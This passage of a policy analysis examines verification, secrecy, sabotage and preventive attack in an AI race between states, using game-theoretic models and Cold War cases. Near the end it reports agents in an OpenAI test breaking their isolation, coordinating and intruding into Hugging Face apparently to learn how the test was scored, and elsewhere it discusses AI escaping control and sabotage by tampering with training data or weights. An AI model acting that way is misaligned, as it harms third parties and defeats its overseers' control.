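Negotiators can sometimes reduce the tradeoff. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. It later realised that it could not give Soviet inspectors that access to its own factories. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders decided that their generals'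 objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

### What an alignment inspection would expose

The tradeoff is more severe when inspectors must look closely and when they would find other secrets nearby. Both are true of an alignment inspection. An inspector with full access to a model's weights could take a copy of the model, whereas someone who inspects a missile factory may learn how to bomb it but does not leave with a missile.

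Inspectors would also want to study how the owner trained the model. The training records would show which methods worked and which failed. That could save a rival months of expensive experiments, and the inspectors could not unlearn what they had understood. Tests can be revealing too. A list of requests that make a model break its rules is useful to a safety engineer, but also to an enemy who wants to turn the model against its owner. If the inspectors asked how the model would behave in a war, they might learn the owner's war plans.

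The owner therefore wants to limit access, while the rival needs a lot of it. A powerful AI could quickly shift the balance of power, which makes cheating tempting, and a state can retrain a model far faster than it can build a battleship. In the simplified example, AI raises the 0.6 and lowers the 0.8.

The missile sensor suggests a solution. Digital fingerprints and the "evaluations bot" that Scher and Thiergart describe are also meant to give inspectors an answer without giving them the model. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reveals only whether a state is complying. But both states would have to trust the third party, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. They also couldn't trust a bot if either side had tampered with it.

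Checking that a rival has no superintelligence project should be safer for the rival than checking whether its AI is aligned, because inspectors could count chips without accessing a model. It would still carry some risk, because an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

### How secrecy feeds on itself

Hiding AI work protects a state's secrets but gives its rival more to fear. Suppose country A is three months ahead of country B in AI, and a six-month lead would be decisive. If A is fairly open, B's analysts may estimate the lead at two to four months, so B can rule out a decisive one. If A hides its work, the analysts may only be able to estimate that the lead is between zero and twelve months. A's AI is no more capable than before, but if B assumes the worst, it has to plan for A having a decisive advantage.

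B naturally hides its own work as a precaution, so that A cannot see B's weaknesses or preparations. A's analysts can then no longer see B's progress, so they cannot rule out that B has caught up with A or overtaken it. Each government may fear that it is a year behind the other, even though at least one of them must be wrong. Each can also cite the other's secrecy as a good reason for its own.

Refusing inspectors raises suspicion, often by more than it should. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is hiding a dangerous project. If 95 per cent of guilty states would refuse inspection, and 80 per cent of innocent ones would too, a refusal should raise that estimate to only about 54 per cent. But if officials assume that only 10 per cent of innocent states would refuse, their estimate will rise to about 90 per cent. American officials made much the same mistake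 about Iraq. A government can guard against it by asking whether it would accept the inspection it is demanding, as the Americans eventually did over missiles.

The race for the first atomic bomb shows the harm this kind of ignorance can do. The United States hurried partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take up the research, as later saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Germany had no reason to tell its enemies that it was failing, even though the news might have slowed them down.

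### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Although secrecy does this much harm, knowing more about a rival also makes a race more dangerous under some conditions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each developer has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

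A developer gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model has three versions. With no information, developers do not know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each knows only its own. With public information, everyone knows everyone's. For two developers, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

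| Enmity | Maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when developers don't know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it or just endanger a victory they would have had anyway. With private information, developers that know they are weak take the risks, but since the stronger developer wins, a reckless one wins only if its rival is also weak. With public information, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. When capabilities vary widely, two developers are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so public information is more dangerous than private. In the fourth row, capabilities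 vary less and the rivals are less hostile, and public information is safer.

An information hazard is true information that does harm when it spreads. The safest column of the table, the no-information case, is probably not available, so governments have to choose between the other two. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. A leading developer today has a much better idea of how far its AI will improve with more chips and training.

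Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one assumption and got a result more favourable to openness. In the original model, the developer with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In theirs, a higher score only improves the odds of winning, and how much it improves them depends on how "decisive" the race is. A developer that leads by half a point wins about 62 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 95 per cent of the time if it is 6.

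They find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, where enmity is 0.9, public information becomes riskier when decisiveness rises above about 6. In their model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they learn they are close. As luck matters more, cutting safety is less likely to win the race, and states that can see each other's position restore safety faster than states that have to guess.

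Openness about AI capability could help or do harm, depending on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, and less decisive when researchers are still searching for something that works. If AI keeps improving mainly because developers apply known methods with more chips, the race may be decisive enough for openness to do harm. If the next advance needs a new idea, openness is more likely to help. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This seems likely to apply to AI, because a system that came second could still escape.

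Their historical cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because each was picked to match one combination of information and distance. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States sped up its own delayed project. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its neighbours.

Neither model allows a losing state to attack. In the model used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that learns it is far behind tends to compete less and take more care, which makes everyone safer. A nuclear-armed government in that position might consider attacking its rival's data centres. Openness about a large gap therefore looks safer in these models than it would be between two states that fear each other.

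### Openness about capability and openness about safety

In both models, the information is about capability, meaning how good each developer is at building AI. Neither covers what happens when developers can see how careful their rivals are, or whether a rival's AI is aligned, so the models are not evidence that states should hide their safety work.

Different forms of openness about safety are likely to have different effects. Sharing safety methods should usually help, because a state that can make its AI safer without slowing down has less reason to cut corners. But some methods would also make the rival stronger. For example, a technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably makes it both less likely to escape and more useful in a war.

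Publishing failures could reduce the pressure to race. A government that learns why a rival's AI went wrong may realise that its own has the same fault, and slow down. But a report that an AI broke out of its test environment also reveals how good the AI is at breaking into computers. The owner may need to describe the fault but leave out the details of what the AI managed to do.

If a state reveals how much care it takes, its rival could become more careful or less careful. In an assurance game, evidence that a rival is holding back to test its systems makes it safer to do the same. But a government that would rather race while its rival holds back might see that caution as a chance to overtake it.

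Openness may also change how hostile the rivals are, which is fixed in both models. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. In their formulas, with a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 1, moving from private to public information raises the risk of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. If the same openness also halved the enmity, the risk would fall to 23 per cent. Nobody has shown that openness would reduce hostility between states that much, but a somewhat smaller reduction would still bring the risk below 33 per cent.

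### Why spying is a poor substitute

A state that cannot get inspectors into its rival's laboratories can send spies, which has sometimes worked well. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit their large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers could easily follow its progress. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors. Satellites later made missile silos similarly easy to monitor.

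The important facts about an AI model are stored on computers, so a spy usually has to break into them or recruit someone who already has access. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that states often break into each other's networks for defensive reasons, such as learning what attacks to expect, and that doing so threatens the other state even when they don't mean it to. A serious cyberattack takes a long time to prepare, so a government that might want to launch one in a crisis has to get inside the target's network well beforehand. The first steps are the same as for espionage. The intruder finds a way in, gains more privileges, learns how the network is laid out and makes sure it can come back. A defender who discovers the intruder at that stage cannot tell whether it is only spying or also preparing an attack.

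Spying on another state's AI can do serious damage even when the aim is only to check whether the AI is aligned. A spy who copies a model's weights to test them has also stolen the model. A spy who can read the training data may also be able to change it, and a small change might make the model behave badly only in rare circumstances. If the owner found the intruder, it would have to ask whether its AI was still aligned, and the available tests might not settle the question.

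A state also gets no credit for good behaviour that its rival discovers by spying. When a state admits inspectors, both governments know what the inspectors saw, and each can take the other's reassurance into account. A spying state has to keep its findings secret to protect its access. It may learn that its rival is holding back, but the rival, unaware of this discovery, may still expect it to race and so race first. The spying state also has to consider whether the rival noticed the intrusion and planted the evidence. Satellites avoid most of these problems because they cannot alter what they photograph and both sides know they are there, but a photograph of a data centre cannot show whether the models inside it are aligned.

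## When doubt leads to sabotage or attack

A government that fears its rival's AI can race, hold back, or try to stop the rival's project by corrupting a training run, cutting off a data centre's power or bombing the building. Iran has already bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be a far bigger step, and a government that cannot see inside the rival's project would have to base that decision on guesswork.

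### Two reasons to strike first

A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from growing stronger, and preemptively when it believes the rival is about to strike. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that the two have much in common, but that preemptive war may be legal and preventive war usually isn't. He thinks an AI race is most likely to lead to war through preventive attack. A crisis can then add the preemptive motive.

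The economist Thomas Schelling explained the preemptive motive in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder may expect this, and so has a reason to shoot first too.

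The pressure to strike first depends on how much a state gains by doing so. Suppose a state would lose 60 units in a war if it struck first and 90 if its rival did. It should strike only if it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 60/90, or about 67 per cent. If AI let the first striker disable most of the other side's forces, so that it lost only 20, the threshold would fall to about 22 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has reason to be nervous too. As Rendall and colleagues point out, fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear was unjustified.

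A state can have a preventive motive for war even when no attack is imminent. Fearon's 1995 article and Robert Powell's later work trace this motive to the commitment problem. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, of which 20 comes in the next year and 80 in the years after. State A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but its rival's AI will cut that to 20 per cent within a year. Each side loses 10 by fighting. If A fights now, it expects 50. If it waits, the rival can give it the whole 20 this year, but next year A could expect only 6 from fighting over the remaining 80, and the rival will have no reason to offer more. Waiting is worth at most 26, so A fights. Both would prefer a permanent settlement that gave A between 50 and 70, but the rival cannot bind itself to honour one once it is stronger.

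If the rival's AI would cut A's chance of winning only to 50 per cent, waiting would be worth up to 50 to A, and the rival could just barely offer enough to keep the peace. Powell therefore emphasizes shifts in power that are both large and fast. A rising state can offset a slow shift with a series of concessions, but it may not have enough to concede at once to offset a sudden one.

### When an attack pays

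Unlike those two states, which know that the shift is coming, a government facing an opaque lead also has to estimate how likely the danger is. Let *p* be that estimate, which combines the chance of misalignment with the chance of hostile use. Let *K* be what the government would lose by attacking, *s* the chance that the attack succeeds, and *L* the loss it fears from the danger.

Without an attack, the government expects to lose *pL*. An attack costs *K* for certain and leaves the danger in place if it fails, so the government then expects to lose *K* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Attacking is the better choice if

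*p* > *K* / (*sL*).

With *L* at 100, *s* at 0.5 and *K* at 20, the threshold is 0.4. Of the two rivals described earlier, only the one that distrusts the technology would attack, because it put the danger at 0.43, while the one that distrusts the government put it at 0.28. A good alignment test would prevent the attack by lowering the first rival's estimate to about 0.16. The weak test would not, because it lowered the estimate only to 0.41.

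| Situation | *K* | *s* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 |
| The rival has nuclear weapons | 60 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.2 (never pays) |
| The same, but war already looks 80 per cent likely | 12 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| The rival has protected or dispersed its project | 20 | 0.2 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Falling behind would be a setback, not a disaster | 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 1.33 (never pays) |
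| Deniable sabotage with a low chance of success | 5 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.25 |

In normal times the threshold for attacking the nuclear-armed rival is above 1, which no probability can exceed, so an attack is never worthwhile, however frightened the attacker is. A crisis can change this without any news about AI, because leaders who expect war anyway count only the extra loss from starting it. If they put the loss from war at 60 and think war is already 80 per cent likely, attacking adds an expected loss of 12, and the threshold falls to 0.24. Both of the worried rivals would then attack. Taiwan is the obvious place for such a crisis, since China claims it and, as Rendall and colleagues note, it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

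A crisis can also raise *p*, because officials may read a refused inspection or a sudden silence at a laboratory as proof of their worst fear. The more decisive they believe an AI lead would be, the larger *L* becomes.

The formula compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can usually wait. Suppose the rival that puts the danger at 0.43 would learn in a year, before any harm was done, whether the danger was real. If it attacks now, it expects to lose 41.5. If it waits and attacks only if the danger proves real, it expects to lose about 30, provided that an attack would still work half the time. Waiting is then better, even though *p* is above the threshold. But if the other state's project will be so well protected in a year that an attack would work only one time in five, the expected loss from waiting is 43, and attacking now is slightly better.

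A closing window is dangerous because it takes away the option of finding out whether the AI is aligned before deciding whether to attack. Inspection reduces the pressure to attack partly by lowering *p*, but also by making it likely that a government that waits will learn something. If nobody will be able to tell in a year whether the AI is aligned, waiting is worth much less.

### Attacking a programme one cannot see

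The target also makes a choice, which depends on what the attacker can observe. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a state decides whether to start a weapons programme that would shift the balance of power, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival can see the programme clearly, the state doesn't start one, because it knows that would bring an attack, and peace holds. If the rival can't see it, the state may hope to finish in secret before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack on ambiguous evidence, even when the state has no programme.

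Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit states that are not arming. The threshold helps to explain this result. If enough states were guilty to push *p* above the threshold, the rival would always attack and a secret programme would not be worthwhile. If too few were guilty for *p* to reach it, the rival would never attack and more states would start programmes. In the simplest case, the share of guilty states therefore settles at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, 60 per cent of attacks hit innocent states. If the attacker's expected losses from war halve, the threshold falls to 0.2 and 80 per cent of attacks hit innocent states, because the stronger threat has deterred more states from arming. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

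AI differs from that model in two ways, and both make matters worse. A state can decide not to start a nuclear weapons programme, but hardly any large state will forgo commercial AI, which may look the same from outside. In the model, the target also knows whether it is guilty, whereas a government that mistakenly believes its AI is aligned doesn't think it is doing anything a rival should attack. Threats that can deter a bid for dominance are therefore much less useful against this kind of mistake.

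### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack can restrain states. If every great power expects its rivals to disable any project aimed at a strategic monopoly, none should think such a project worth starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy, and that governments need only recognise it.

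The threat escalates from spying to covert sabotage, which makes a model perform disappointingly without revealing why. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that a state could protect itself by putting its data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Rivals could also attack before the site was finished.

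Hendrycks and colleagues favour understandings between states not to fortify their AI projects, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation. They also want rivals to make the steps of escalation clear to each other, so that neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. Inspections would help attackers spare data centres that only run consumer services, and states could share off-switches. They intend the standoff to buy time for better verification, not to last for decades.

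The threat is most believable from the state that is behind. Mueller observes that such a state might gladly lose its own AI project in exchange for destroying the leader's, as a chess player might trade a rook for a queen. He credits the idea to an essay he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr. But if the trailing state would gain from this exchange, the leader cannot deter it by threatening to do the same in return, even when the leader has done nothing to deserve an attack.

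Deterrence also depends on not sabotaging states that comply, because a leading state that expects sabotage however carefully it behaves has no reason to hold back.

### What a saboteur would have to know

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, an AI project becomes dangerous gradually. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the main objections from his essay with Rehman and Mueller, which are that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He also finds the threat of attack unbelievable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

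David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, examines the conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He compares MAIM with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international ban whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Such schemes assume that outsiders can monitor and interrupt some level of progress, and that interrupting it will prevent AI smarter than humans.

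Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one candidate for this level, the "intelligence recursion" that worries them most, in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. They distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research. The distinction is clear in principle but would be hard for a foreign spy to apply, because AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building new systems, and a laboratory could remove people from the process gradually. The spy would have to notice when people no longer made any important decisions.

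In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against relying on mutual sabotage because deterrence with AI differs from nuclear deterrence. They also question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage at all, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most plausible route to dominance is a recursion, in which AI speeds up AI research. If research sped up enough, a lead of a few months could become very large.

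The reply strengthens the motive for sabotage, but it weakens the case that sabotage would come in time. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a tenfold speedup, which fits ten years of progress into one. If spies needed three months to confirm that a recursion had begun, the project would by then have made two and a half years of progress at the old rate. A slow recursion leaves time to detect it, but rivals may then also have time to catch up, and so less need to attack.

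Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development partly because nobody could verify it, but sabotage requires much of the same information as verification. They could reasonably reply that a saboteur can act on suspicion, whereas a treaty inspector needs something closer to proof, and that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, attackers hit innocent targets because they act on suspicion.

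A saboteur would not need to know whether the rival's AI was aligned. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a rival's superintelligence as a threat to survival either way, and AI Frontiers gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Sabotage therefore avoids the hardest problem of verification. Its serious drawback is that the threat of it gives states no reason to make their AI safe, because a state that spent years doing so would be as much a target as one that had not tried.

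Sabotage could cause the misalignment that the attacker fears. The methods Hendrycks and colleagues list include tampering with training data and with a model's weights. If tampering only slowed the project, the owner might still build a powerful AI, with new faults that nobody had looked for. Suppose the rival that distrusts the government tried sabotage and failed. If the attempt raised the chance of misalignment from 0.1 to 0.3, the danger would rise from 0.28 to 0.44.

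Covert sabotage also does little to deter rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. A government whose model underperformed might therefore never learn that the model had been sabotaged as a warning, or it might blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

Sabotage would be more likely to work against a project concentrated at a few sites. If each attack has an independent 80 per cent chance of success and the attacker must disable every site, the chance of stopping the project is 80 per cent with one site, about 33 per cent with five and about 1 per cent with twenty. The attacker may not need to disable them all, since losing half its chips could set a project back by months. But if an attack delays the project by only a few months, the attacker has to repeat it against a state that is now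 angry and better prepared.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later reviewed the debate and split the proposal into three claims so that readers can judge each one. That seems right, because deterrence fails if any one of them is false. The threat of sabotage might well discourage a single huge project that announced its aim of dominating the world. It looks much weaker against commercial AI development spread over many sites, which is closer to what governments face now.

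### Who is most likely to attack

Some RAND researchers think preventive war over AI is unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that create pressure for it. A later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds a low probability of war in each. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

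The threshold suggests why. A state that already has AGI may be better at cyberattacks, which raises *s*, and at defending itself, which lowers *K*. It has also seen what AGI can do, so it has less doubt about *L*. A state without AGI lacks these advantages, but it may foresee an attack by the monopolist, which would give it a preemptive motive as well as the preventive one.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Either country might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it became clear that the rival's AI was improving explosively.

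Leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy will therefore not attack over it, but they will not prepare for loss of control either. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND study that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI could become might make war more likely, but that keeping them uninformed is not an attractive alternative. Mueller advises a country in the lead to avoid overselling the military value of AGI when its rival is nervous, though he admits that companies looking for investors have good reasons to oversell it.

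### Making attacks fail

A state can also discourage attacks on its own AI. Mueller groups the options into three: protect the AI so that attacks fail, threaten retaliation so that attacking would do the rival too much harm, and reassure the rival so that it sees less need to attack. In the formula, protection lowers *s*, retaliation raises *K*, and reassurance lowers *p* or *L*.

Limiting the damage from an attack can conflict with deterring it. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places, so that an attack would not kill people in cities. But Mueller notes that a state can make its threat to retaliate more believable by placing likely targets near civilians. Remote sites would therefore make an attack more tempting. Precise warnings can also weaken deterrence, because a rival that knows exactly which act will bring retaliation can safely do anything just short of it.

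Protective measures seldom threaten anyone. Spare capacity and backup power, for example, make a country harder to sabotage without helping it to invade a neighbour. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) centres on this kind of protection. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI development takes, rather than to win the race or slow progress. Mueller warns elsewhere that companies may resist the cost, and that a rival can attack whatever remains unprotected.

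Resilience works against MAIM, which needs both sides to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival, and the numbers above partly support this. A well-protected project has a threshold of 1.0, so hardly anyone would attack it. But while the protection is being built, a worried rival can see that an attack's chance of success will soon fall from 0.5 to 0.2, so attacking now is slightly better for it than waiting. Protection is therefore safest if states build it early, before either side believes the other is close to a decisive advantage.

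### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

In his 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that much of the alarm about losing the AI race overlooks nuclear weapons. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI that made a country vastly richer, or its army far better, would not change that.

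To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, the chance that at least one survived would still be about 63 per cent.

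One objection is that the weapons might not fail independently, since an AI that broke into the rival's command system could disable them all at once. Fearon replies that states already isolate these systems from outside networks to a significant degree and could do so more strictly. A break-in might also disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

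Defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course at random, decoys are cheap, and a state whose missiles were stopped could try to smuggle in a small bomb. Fearon grants that no argument could rule out an AI with unlimited powers, such as control over people's minds. But he points out that a government worried about such an AI would have little reason to race for one, because it couldn't trust even its own leaders with that power.

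He compares a pre-nuclear war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. A state with superior AI could still harm and threaten its rival, but if the rival's survival were at stake, it could respond by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

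If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons discourage preventive attack by raising *K* for anyone who attacks and lowering *L* for anyone who falls behind. With *K* at 60 and *L* at 30, the threshold is 4. Even in the crisis that reduced *K* to 12, it would be 0.8, well above either rival's estimate of the danger.

Fearon's argument is limited to what a hostile government could do with AI. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own ends. Nuclear weapons cannot deter an AI that has no cities to lose, so they offer little comfort to a state that mainly fears its rival's AI escaping. Fearon also acknowledges that efforts to restore a deterrent could bring new risks. He mentions hiding weapons in or near the enemy's country, and programming missiles before launch so that they need no further contact, which might make them impossible to recall.

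Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a planned first strike merely because AI had made it more likely to succeed. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is tempted to strike first. Mueller agrees that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do. A government that believes its deterrent is about to fail may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

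### When an accident looks like an attack

A computer failure during a crisis may be the first sign of an attack. Fearon notes that an armed force may not know whether an enemy has got into its systems or it has made a mistake of its own. He thinks this uncertainty could slightly favor peace, since commanders who distrust their own systems will be less willing to start a complicated operation. But a defender that believes an attack has begun may react differently.

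Suppose a state's missile-warning network would fail in 90 per cent of surprise attacks, but also in 10 per cent of ordinary weeks. In calm times, when officials put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, a failure should raise their estimate only to about 8 per cent. In a crisis, when they start at 20 per cent, it should raise their estimate to about 69 per cent. That is just above the 67 per cent at which striking first became the better choice in the earlier example, so a technical fault during a crisis could start a war.

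An accident involving AI can look like a deliberate attack. A misaligned AI agent might search for a way into someone else's network, which a faulty satellite would not do. The break-in at Hugging Face shows the difficulty investigators would face. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, at least four days after Hugging Face knew about the attack. The two reports that Rendall and colleagues cite came from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR.

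METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how a test OpenAI had set them was scored. An outsider who saw hundreds of coordinated intruders would be more likely to suspect a foreign intelligence service than a test that had gone wrong. The victim was a company in peacetime, and OpenAI eventually published an account. If agents broke into a rival's military network during a confrontation over Taiwan, the rival's government might not wait a week for an explanation, and might not believe it.

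Frequent accidents would also make sabotage less risky, because attackers could blame runaway agents. The table gave deniable sabotage a cost of 5, which could be 2 for the operation plus a 5 per cent chance of retaliation costing 60. If the victim could identify a deliberate attack half the time, the cost would rise to 32 and the threshold from 0.25 to 1.6, so sabotage would never be worthwhile. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks desirable without qualification.

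Tracing an attack to a rival's computers would still not show whether anyone had ordered it. The best evidence would be the agents' instructions and activity records, which the rival holds. If the agents had escaped the rival's control, it could at least warn the victim while they were still running, using a direct channel for reporting incidents like the one the United States and China announced in September 2026. The warning would help most if it came before the victim discovered the escape, because it would then be harder to mistake for an excuse, but the rival would first have to notice the escape itself.

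## What past rivalries and simulated AI races show

Evidence on how governments behave when they cannot check each other's AI has to come from rivalries over older weapons and from role-play, because no two states are known to have fought for that reason. In several Cold War cases, one side could not see what the other was doing and guessed wrong, and in Iraq a wrong guess contributed to a war.

### The missile gap

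In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first long-range missile, and six weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik. American officials feared that it would soon have enough missiles to destroy their bombers on the ground. They could not see into Soviet factories, so intelligence analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it made a great effort, and politicians took that figure as a forecast. The official estimates fell as the evidence improved:

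| Date of estimate | Soviet long-range missiles in or around 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500, by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The Soviet Union had built so few missiles because its first model was cumbersome and took hours to prepare for launch, and its leaders preferred to wait for a better one. The early estimates started as a worst-case assumption but came to be treated as a prediction. Institutional interests probably influenced the estimates too. In June 1961, Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles and bombers, thought the official figure was too low, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few missiles.

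The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights together, and about a year later satellite evidence had led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet missiles sharply. The United States continued its buildup anyway, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians disagree about how much fear of a Soviet lead had mattered. Desmond Ball argued that the size of the force came out of bargaining between the White House, the Pentagon and Congress, and Christopher Preble has stressed how useful the supposed missile gap was to John F. Kennedy in the 1960 election. If they are right, uncertainty about Soviet forces helped start the buildup, but better information was not enough to stop it once so many people had other reasons to continue.

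The satellite photographs that removed an American fear also put the Soviet Union in a worse position, because it now had good reason to fear an attack. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, worked out how the United States might destroy the small Soviet force in a limited first strike, though nobody ordered one. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead, and Moscow learned from this that its bluff had failed. Many historians count this among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year, along with his wish to protect Fidel Castro's government.

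### A hidden programme and an imagined one

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspectors. Within two years the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines and vaccines and secretly developed weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western agencies suspected it existed, particularly after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but had little idea of its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

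Many Soviet scientists seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating as well. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or converted to other work. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation to report that an American programme existed. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American official, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to pass Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work, and that these reports may have encouraged the Soviet expansion.

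It is hard to establish how much the belief mattered. The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new ones, and this also brought money to a neglected science. An imagined American programme probably made the work easier to justify to people like Alibek, but the project might have gone ahead without it. In any case, the United States gained little trust by giving up its weapons, because Soviet officials had no good way to confirm this and some had reasons not to believe it.

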